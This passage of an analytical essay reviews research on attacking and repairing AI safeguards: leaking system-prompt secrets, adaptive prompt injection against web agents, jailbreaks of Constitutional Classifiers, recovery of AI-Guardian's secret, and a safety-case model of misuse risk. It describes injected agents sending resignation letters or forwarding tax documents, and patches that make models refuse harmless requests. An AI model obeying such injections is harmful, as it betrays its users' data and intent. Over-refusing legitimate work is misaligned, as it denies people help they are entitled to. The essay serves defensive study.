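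The attacker had one unrealistic advantage, which was that the program scoring its attempts had access to the secrets. The attacker could therefore tell a real token from one the model had made up, whereas a criminal would have to try the token to find out. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, which is true of each one used alone. When they combined these defences without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to have leaked a complete secret.

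The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on it, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scorer, like the filter, detected leaks by matching text. If a reply had contained a secret in encoded form, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their attacker had no way to discover it, but someone who had read the filter's code would probably notice it at once. Six of the seven researchers also list addresses at Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing and that the paper recommends.

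### What knowing the defence adds

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers who each put a pop-up on a web page to trick an AI agent into downloading a file, entering a password or granting a permission. One knew nothing about the defence and used a fixed pop-up. The other knew the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and could revise the page over up to ten rounds of feedback.

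The tests covered browser agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links, and computer agents, which receive only the screenshot. The averages for the ignorant attacker are calculated from the paper's results for each defence.

| Defence | Agent | Ignorant attacker | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Browser | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Computer | 24.3% | 78.3% |
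| ICD | Computer | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Computer | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Browser | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Average of 11 defences | Browser | 81% | 92% |
| Average of 10 defences | Computer | 78% | 92% |

The average differences were only 11 and 14 percentage points because most of the defences were already useless against the fixed pop-up. But where a defence had worked, the second attacker usually did much better. SnapGuard, for example, inspects screenshots for signs of an injection, and nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was. Visual complexity had little to do with whether the page was malicious, so the check protected the agent only until an attacker found out about it.

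It's unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge, since only the second attacker got feedback. The tests of MELON better separate the effect of knowledge from that of feedback, because both searches adapted to feedback. Knowing the design still helped considerably.

### Practising on another model

An attacker who can't query her target can sometimes develop the attack on another model, where the target's operator won't see the failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues refined pages against one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on which they worked 97% of the time with browser agents and 98% with computer agents. Without further changes, the pages worked 84% to 95% of the time on agents running two other models, Gemma and Muse.

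The same defence protected all three models, so this attacker still needed a copy of the defence to practise on. A copy is easy to get if the defence is a published prompt or an open detector. If it is a company's private filter, she would have to build a substitute, as Carlini and Wagner did when they attacked the dropout detector, and hope that it made the same mistakes as the real filter.

### Constitutional Classifiers

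Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a partly secret defence that has been attacked over a long period. They are language models that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples, which another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It has mainly tested them against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

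In the first test, which Sharma and colleagues describe, the testers learnt the system's architecture and received ten forbidden questions. For most of the test, they could also submit an attack, find out which answers had passed, and try once more. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge that followed that February. Participants could read the published paper, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They gave sample questions and marking schemes to the testers of the final version, but don't say whether they also explained the design.

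| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 183 active testers, about 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak; the best tester got fully detailed answers to 6 of 10 questions |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Final version, 2026 | About 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak; one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find |

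The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its result shows what a filter can do when there is no limit on how often it refuses. The challenge is better evidence of how long attackers take to succeed. Nobody got through in the first five days, then four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic points out that real attackers have no grader and would have to follow a recipe to find out whether it worked. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

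Testers attacking Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours of work each. This version refused far fewer harmless messages than the prototype, which may explain part of the difference. On a later version, ordinary testers found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

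The final version had the lowest rate of serious flaws, one in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. But the difference could be due to chance. If the new system were no better than the old, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in that many attempts (treating the attempts as independent). Simon Willison made a different criticism of the first test on his weblog. He thought a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

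### An attacker who sees only "blocked"

AISI has since described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully automated attack that uses only one piece of information about each message, whether the filter blocked it. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Testers who knew the architecture had spent thousands of hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. At least for this defence, then, persistent feedback may help an attacker more than a description of the design.

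*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, however, reports that its attack is hard to stop in any single exchange but triggers a relatively large number of flags while the attacker is using feedback to develop it. An operator would miss this pattern by looking at one message at a time, but could count the flags for each account and close the account before the attack is finished.

AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, but the time they needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. That would put off a casual user, but several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

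### AI-Guardian's secret patch

AI-Guardian was a defence for image classifiers that relied openly on a secret. Its developers trained a model to give scrambled labels to images with a secret patch over certain pixels, so that a "3" might come out as a "7". To classify an image, the server added the patch and then unscrambled the model's answer. Even an attacker who had the model wasn't supposed to be able to fool the complete system without the patch and the scrambling rule. The developers argued that she would have to hack the server to get them.

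Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all of the defence's secrets by sending the server ordinary queries. If changing one pixel makes no difference to the server's answer, the patch must cover that pixel. Checking every pixel in a 28 by 28 image takes 785 queries, or 13 minutes at one query a second. Carlini could work out the scrambling rule from the public model alone, and the patch's contents from the answers already collected. Each step worked perfectly on all 100 models that Carlini trained to test it. On the developers' own models, robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%, and the developers accepted that the attack worked.

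The attacker didn't have to guess the secret, because each query settled one pixel. Guessing would have been infeasible, since there are about 10^236 ways to choose which of the 784 pixels to cover. The server also made the attack easier by returning raw scores, which revealed more than labels alone would have. GPT-4 wrote all the code to Carlini's instructions, although he says he could have done it faster himself.

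### When a developer can count a secret

Secrets protect many systems. Banks rely on four-digit PINs, and nobody can read a well-encrypted message without the key. A secret in an AI defence can deserve the same trust if it is small, the developer can replace it, and someone has measured how fast it leaks.

A secret is small if the developer can say exactly what has to stay hidden and who or what holds it. A small secret can still be hard to guess, since a 128-bit key fits on one line but has more than 10^38 possible values. A filter's design fails this condition because too many people know it. Carlini also complained that AI-Guardian's developers never defined the set of patches to choose from and only advised users to try different patterns. The faulty privacy program's secret was too easy to guess, because the program could produce only 100 sets of noise and an attacker could try them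 all.

A company can replace a password in a minute, but replacing AI-Guardian's patch meant retraining the model, because the model had learnt the patch. Sometimes a developer can do better and delete the secret, as with the random numbers from DP-SGD, which nobody needs after training. This kind of randomness also holds up well against repeated queries. Athalye and colleagues beat randomised image defences by averaging over many random draws, but a released DP-SGD model contains the noise from only one training run, so more queries don't give an attacker a second draw.

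The rate of leakage depends on what the system reveals as well as on the secret. Someone guessing a six-digit PIN has one chance in 100,000 of getting it within ten tries. If the machine also showed which digits were right, ten tries would always be enough. Developers can measure this rate by attacking their own system, as Carlini attacked AI-Guardian, and then replace the secret long before an attacker could recover it. AI-Guardian would have needed a new patch much more often than every 785 queries. A service that handles 100,000 queries a day receives 785 in 11 minutes.

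Such a measurement depends on the attack used to make it. Carlini's first successful version needed hundreds of thousands of queries, so a developer who relied on that figure would have overestimated how long the secret would last by a factor of several hundred. Developers therefore need a large safety margin. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that a defence has to keep adapting to deter attackers who learn by querying, and that the attackers must then adapt too.

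Query limits and account bans slow the rate at which attackers learn about a system. If an operator had recognised the attacks in Deep and colleagues' study and closed an account after every ten, the attacker would have needed between 39 and 277 accounts to break the defences that failed. That many accounts would be expensive for a prankster, though probably not for a criminal gang. Like Blacklight, these measures do nothing against an attacker who practises on a copy of the system.

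A password in a system prompt is small and easy to replace, but in that study it leaked after a few hundred or a few thousand messages. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping it in a separate service the model can call, so the model never receives the password and can't reveal it.

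## Whether failures can be seen and repaired before they do harm

A password that leaks from a system prompt does no harm if the company notices the leak and replaces the password before anyone uses it. Supporters of reactive defence hope to deal with jailbreaks and prompt injections in the same way. This works only if the operator sees the attack, any damage done before the repair is small or reversible, and the repair stops both the original attack and its variants without breaking anything else.

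A developer who meets three of the four may still gain very little. Even a perfect repair is no use if nobody notices the attack, and noticing it within minutes doesn't help if all the damage happened in the first minute.

### Attacks that leave a trace

A jailbreak on a hosted chatbot passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can keep a copy of every message, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will recognise the attack. If the same filter blocks dangerous answers and raises the alarm, a jailbreak that gets past the filter also triggers no alarm. The developer is more likely to notice the failed attempts that came before. The Boundary Point attack, for example, triggered many flags during its development. But someone who buys a finished jailbreak skips that stage and may succeed with her first message.

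An attacker can work on a released model without contacting its owner. In the reconstruction experiments by Balle and colleagues, the attacker already had every training record except the target. With those records and the released parameters, she could do the rest on her own computers. A hospital whose published model was attacked this way might never learn of it. Membership inference on a hosted model can be nearly as hard to detect, because a query about one patient's record looks much like ordinary use.

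Prompt injections vary more in how easily users can notice and repair the harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives two examples for its browser agent. In a demonstration, a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. A real user would hear about that quickly and could probably explain. In a hypothetical example, the agent forwards tax documents to a stranger while summarising the user's inbox. That user might get a good summary and suspect nothing, and she couldn't get the documents back even if she found out.

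### Photographs that nobody can recall

The clearest evidence about irreversible harm comes from Fawkes and LowKey, programs that ordinary people have used to defend themselves against face recognition. The programs slightly alter a person's photographs before she posts them online. If a company collects the altered photographs for a face-recognition system, the system should associate her with features she doesn't have and fail to recognise her in an unaltered picture from a security camera. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

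Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both programs on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all the photographs of that person that the company would collect. The programs worked well against an ordinary recognition model, which misidentified their users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

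A company has two ways to defeat programs that alter photographs to prevent facial recognition. It can run these publicly available programs on other people's photographs and train a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. When researchers tested this, the model recognised protected users as reliably as it recognised the average person. The company can also wait for a better recognition model and apply it to the photographs it already has. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the one model it had targeted.

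Fawkes's developers released a stronger version in April 2021, which always fooled the recognition model it now targeted. But if half of a user's photographs had been processed with the old version and half with the new one, that model misidentified her only 6% of the time. People who had relied on the first version therefore couldn't regain their protection by updating. The new version also failed against MagFace, a recognition model released a month earlier.

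Faces change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise her at 30. Once the company has a model that resists the alterations in its old photographs, it doesn't need any she posts later. Users also can't check whether their protection works, because the company keeps its model private.

The attacker or defender who can adapt last usually has the advantage. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera can choose it after the company has settled on a model. A chatbot's developer has to commit to a filter before attackers study it, but can change it the next day. A person who posts a photograph, or a hospital that publishes a model, has only one chance to protect it.

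Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider a program that alters each user's photographs using secret randomness unique to that user. A company might not be able to learn from running such a program on other people's photographs, but nobody had designed one, and it wouldn't stop a company that waited for a newer model. They conclude that people need laws against the misuse of face recognition. Their evidence is weaker for LowKey than for Fawkes, because the only newer model that defeated LowKey was one they had built themselves, and they knew of no face-recognition product like it.

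Where data can't be recalled, a developer can sometimes limit in advance what an attack could reach. According to Tech Digest, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations in December 2025 to concentrate on reducing the impact of prompt injection, because they may never be able to prevent it fully. OpenAI's browser has a mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts. An agent that isn't logged in to anyone's email can't forward tax documents from it, whether or not OpenAI has seen the attack before. This mode is less convenient, since many of the tasks people want done require an account. Fortune also describes a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users aware and in control when the agent is on a sensitive site.

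### Winning 115 rounds out of 117

Even when an operator sees an attack in time, the repair may stop only that attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair ordinary software in five test environments. The flaws had no public descriptions or fixes for the agents to look up. In one experiment, a defending agent changed the program's source code, and an attacking agent then read the change and tried again. The defender won a round only if the program still built and worked, and resisted attack.

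The defender submitted code changes in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. This doesn't prove that quick repairs are hopeless, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 were successful attacks on a working repair. In at least one, the defender had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds also weren't independent, because they came from continuing sessions in which one bad repair could lead to another.

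A second measure from the same study gives a much less extreme result. It covers 524 periods in which the defender had stopped the original exploit and the researchers had tested at least one other. Another exploit worked in 92 of them, or about 18%. Some of these periods fell in the middle of a repair, so the rate for finished repairs could be higher or lower. Either way, a developer who tests a patch only against the attack that prompted it will sometimes wrongly conclude that the vulnerability is fixed.

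The agents often made this mistake. Of the 12 scored repairs of undisclosed flaws that an agent had called complete, nine earned less than full marks. In a separate test on 209 publicly known flaws, three AI systems repaired between 57% and 85%. That test mainly checked whether the patch stopped the known exploit, which is an easier standard.

Software flaws are only partly comparable with jailbreaks. A programmer can often trace an exploit to a few lines of code and correct them for every possible input. A jailbreak can't be traced to particular lines, and retraining a model only makes it more likely to refuse similar messages. Testers also have no formal definition of a harmful reply, while the results of software tests are fairly definite. These differences make models harder to repair. On the other hand, the attacking agent could read every patch, while someone attacking a hosted chatbot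 normally sees only its answers. The chatbot's developer can also update it for all users at once, without waiting for them to install anything. The figure of 115 out of 117 is therefore a poor guide to how often a repaired filter would fail.

### Repairing Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It describes how Google DeepMind attacked its Gemini models and trained them on the results. The attacker used injections to try to make Gemini send out private information from the conversation. She didn't know what that information was or exactly what the user had asked for, so she needed an injection that would work in many conversations.

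The researchers tried to repair Gemini 2.0's weaknesses in Gemini 2.5 by generating thousands of successful injections, pairing each with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and training the new model on the pairs. A set of 1,799 old injections that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

New attacks, tailored to Gemini 2.5, did much better. The table shows how often each method got the model to reveal a passport number. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool, but none that misused the calendar tool.

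| Attack method | Tool misused | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic write their injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random-looking text. The repair worked almost completely against new random-looking injections, even with a tool left out of the training. It reduced Actor-Critic's success by the same proportion, about 38%, with both tools, but barely helped against TAP with the calendar tool. So whether a repair covers variants can depend on the kind of variant, and the 18% from the old injections did not show this. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have thought the model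 more robust than it was. Peng and colleagues' rapid response may have a similar gap, because they tested it only on variants chosen in advance.

Adding a warning helped more than the training did. When Shi and colleagues followed the retrieved material with a warning telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 had been 10.8%. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as a passport number with a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such a warning may be difficult to use in a real product.

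### Harmless neighbours

A repair that makes an assistant refuse legitimate requests moves the harm to the people making those requests. This damage is easy to miss if it affects only requests that resemble the attack. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured it in *PatchBench* for activation steering, a kind of repair that changes a model's internal signals while it answers, without changing its parameters.

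The study began with jailbreaks that had worked. It selected each model's 50 clearest failures from 15,314 harmful prompts put to eight open models. For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same alarming words. For example, one original prompt asks how to make a pistol fire silently using common tools. A harmless prompt with the same structure might ask how to make a bicycle run silently using common tools, and one with the same words might ask how police identify the sound of a pistol.

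A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the neighbours. The researchers tried four steering methods and tested each repaired model on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam. The table shows some of the results before and after the repair.

| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in exam score (points) |
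|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.3 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.2 |

With CAST, the repaired Llama model did almost exactly as well on the exam as before, but it refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours. CAST intervenes only when a prompt produces certain patterns inside the model. Exam questions probably seldom produce them, but questions that share wording with a jailbreak often do. On Mistral, AlphaSteer hardly affected the harmless neighbours but lowered the exam score by ten points. A developer needs both kinds of test, because either one alone would have passed a damaging repair.

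These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and most developers of hosted chatbots repair filters by retraining them, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems. The testing method should still apply, and it gives reason to doubt some reassuring results. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary messages to ChatGPT, few of which would resemble a jailbreak. Shi and colleagues report that their training made Gemini no worse at other tasks, and cite its high score on a public leaderboard, another general measure. Neither result rules out worse performance on harmless requests that resemble the repaired attacks. Sangfor addresses this problem more directly by training its filter on harmless requests in the style of each new jailbreak.

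Repairs may also interfere with one another. A model that answers 97% of the harmless requests that resemble each jailbreak looks fine after one repair, but a developer who makes a new repair every day needs to know whether the losses accumulate. Canesse and colleagues leave this question to future work.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Each of the four conditions is a matter of degree, so a developer needs a way to weigh them together. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how an imaginary developer could do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a chatbot's help.

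The calculation begins with a test in which experts write requests that such a novice might make, and a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get useful answers to them. The red team knows at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and may buy jailbreaks or look for them online. The test produces a curve for each tester that shows how many requests she had got answered after a given number of hours.

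Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer only tells a tester when she would have lost her account, and adds to her total the time she would have needed to replace it. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The realistic part of the threat model comes next. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D), and how long people persist before they give up. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time without any chatbot, and with an unprotected one. Suppose that an attacker with an unprotected chatbot makes Q requests a day, and that evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days. Then

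$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success with an unprotected and a protected chatbot. In words, the safeguards don't change how much the answers help. They only make the attacker wait longer for them, and some attackers won't wait. If f_T(t) describes how long attackers persist and p_none is the chance of success without a chatbot, the expected yearly damage that the chatbot adds is

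$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\left[p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\right]f_T(t)\,dt .$$

(The paper prints p_pre in its formula for the risk without a chatbot, but its definitions show that it means p_none.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a project that needs 60 answers, and that one in ten of those who get all the answers succeeds. With an unprotected chatbot and three answers a day, the project takes 20 days. If half the people persist that long, there will be 0.5 successes a year. Now suppose that evading the safeguards adds two days per answer. The project then takes 140 days, and if only one person in 50 persists that long, there will be 0.02 successes a year. If 0.01 successes a year would have happened without any chatbot, the protected chatbot adds 0.01 a year, or one success per century.

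All the safeguards in this example can be broken, so they would all have failed a test based only on whether the red team could break them. The calculation counts the delay they cause in their favour, as critics of worst-case testing want. But it measures that delay using testers who are more skilled and better informed than the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

### Why the test patches after three answers

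The hypothetical developer also repairs its safeguards while the chatbot is in use. It retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on jailbreaks that the filters caught, that appeared online, or that people reported for a reward. The red team's test has to include these repairs, or it will make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

Testers work faster than real attackers. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak may be able to use only about three answers a day, because she spends the rest of her time acting on them, so the developer can often patch the jailbreak before she gets many. A tester with the same jailbreak already has the full list of requests and could finish it in an afternoon, too soon for a daily patch to affect her score. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

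This is reasonable if an attacker can't decide on her next question until she has acted on the last answer. It seems too generous to the developer if the attacker can plan ahead, because she could collect a month's worth of answers on the first day and use them later. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' judgment that novices wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day.

### One jailbreak, noticed on day 1 or day 89

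A daily patch starts only after someone notices the jailbreak. Another example with invented numbers shows how much this delay matters. Suppose a universal jailbreak begins to circulate and one new person starts using it each day. Each person gets three answers a day and never gives up. The repair always takes one day and works perfectly.

| Developer notices on | Repair complete at the end of | People who finish a 60-answer project | People who wanted a single dangerous answer |
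|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Day 29 | Day 30 | 11 | 30 |
| Day 89 | Day 90 | 71 | 90 |

For the long project, the same weakness either does no harm or helps 71 people, depending only on when the developer notices it. For people who want one answer, even the fastest response in the table comes too late to stop two of them. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach probably doesn't work for harms that happen this quickly, and leave such harms as an open problem.

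The zero in the table may also not hold over time, because attackers keep the answers they got before each repair. If a new jailbreak appears every month and works for a week, a patient attacker collects 21 answers a month and has all 60 in the third month. A developer that measured only how quickly it fixed each jailbreak would record one week every time and miss the growing total. Clymer and colleagues' curves would show the problem, since they count the total number of requests that a tester has fulfilled, but only if testing continued for months. The safety case has the red team continue its work for as long as the chatbot is in use.

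Clymer and colleagues also give the developer one month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. They tested whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers who had just begun still needed time. If the developer couldn't repair the safeguards within the month, it could restrict access to the chatbot. Restricting access works even when nobody understands the attack, but it isn't an option for a developer who has released the model's parameters.

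Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain numbers. The result depends heavily on how willing novices are to spend months on a crime, which experts have to guess. Choosing cautious values every time could produce alarms that nobody believes. But the calculation shows which guess a disagreement depends on. Someone who thinks attackers will persist for a year can enter that figure and see whether the chatbot would still stay below the limit.

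### How developers combine the approaches

The large developers combine strong tests with quick repairs. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent, and lets it try each injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the agent's actions and its full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so the attacking model knows more than real attackers do, and OpenAI hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before they do. The company says the model has already found strategies that appeared neither in its human testing nor in outside reports.

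Each new kind of attack is used to train the agent, and may also lead to changes in the monitoring or instructions around it. OpenAI can use attacks it observes in real use in the same way. This only partly solves the problem of seeing failures before they do harm. Soon after OpenAI launched the browser in October 2025, Fortune reported that users were posting examples of successful injections, including one that used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. OpenAI's account of its December update doesn't give attack success rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how well the fix works against variants.

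Google runs its adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Shi and colleagues doubt that training alone can make a model immune, and aim to make attacks more expensive. They are still some way from that goal, since a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. They also want tests to concentrate on attacks that would appeal to real adversaries, especially ones that are cheap to build and work on many users at once. So the attacker in Google's tests is adaptive, but has a realistic goal and realistic access.

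As outside testers, the AI Security Institute's experts look for weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI can then fix. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which helped its evaluations.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, extend the search to people no company would have thought to hire. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the AI Security Institute with the NCSC, explores how far software companies' methods for handling reported flaws can work for AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies broadly welcomed the bounty programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies have also suggested principles for running such programmes. According to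 Professional Security, these principles draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

A bounty competes with the black market for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks on that market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay, so that it can patch them. Piao, Li and Woods point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that the reporting process depends on companies accepting and rewarding reports. It also depends on their ability to act on the reports, and a hospital can't repair copies of its model that people have already downloaded.
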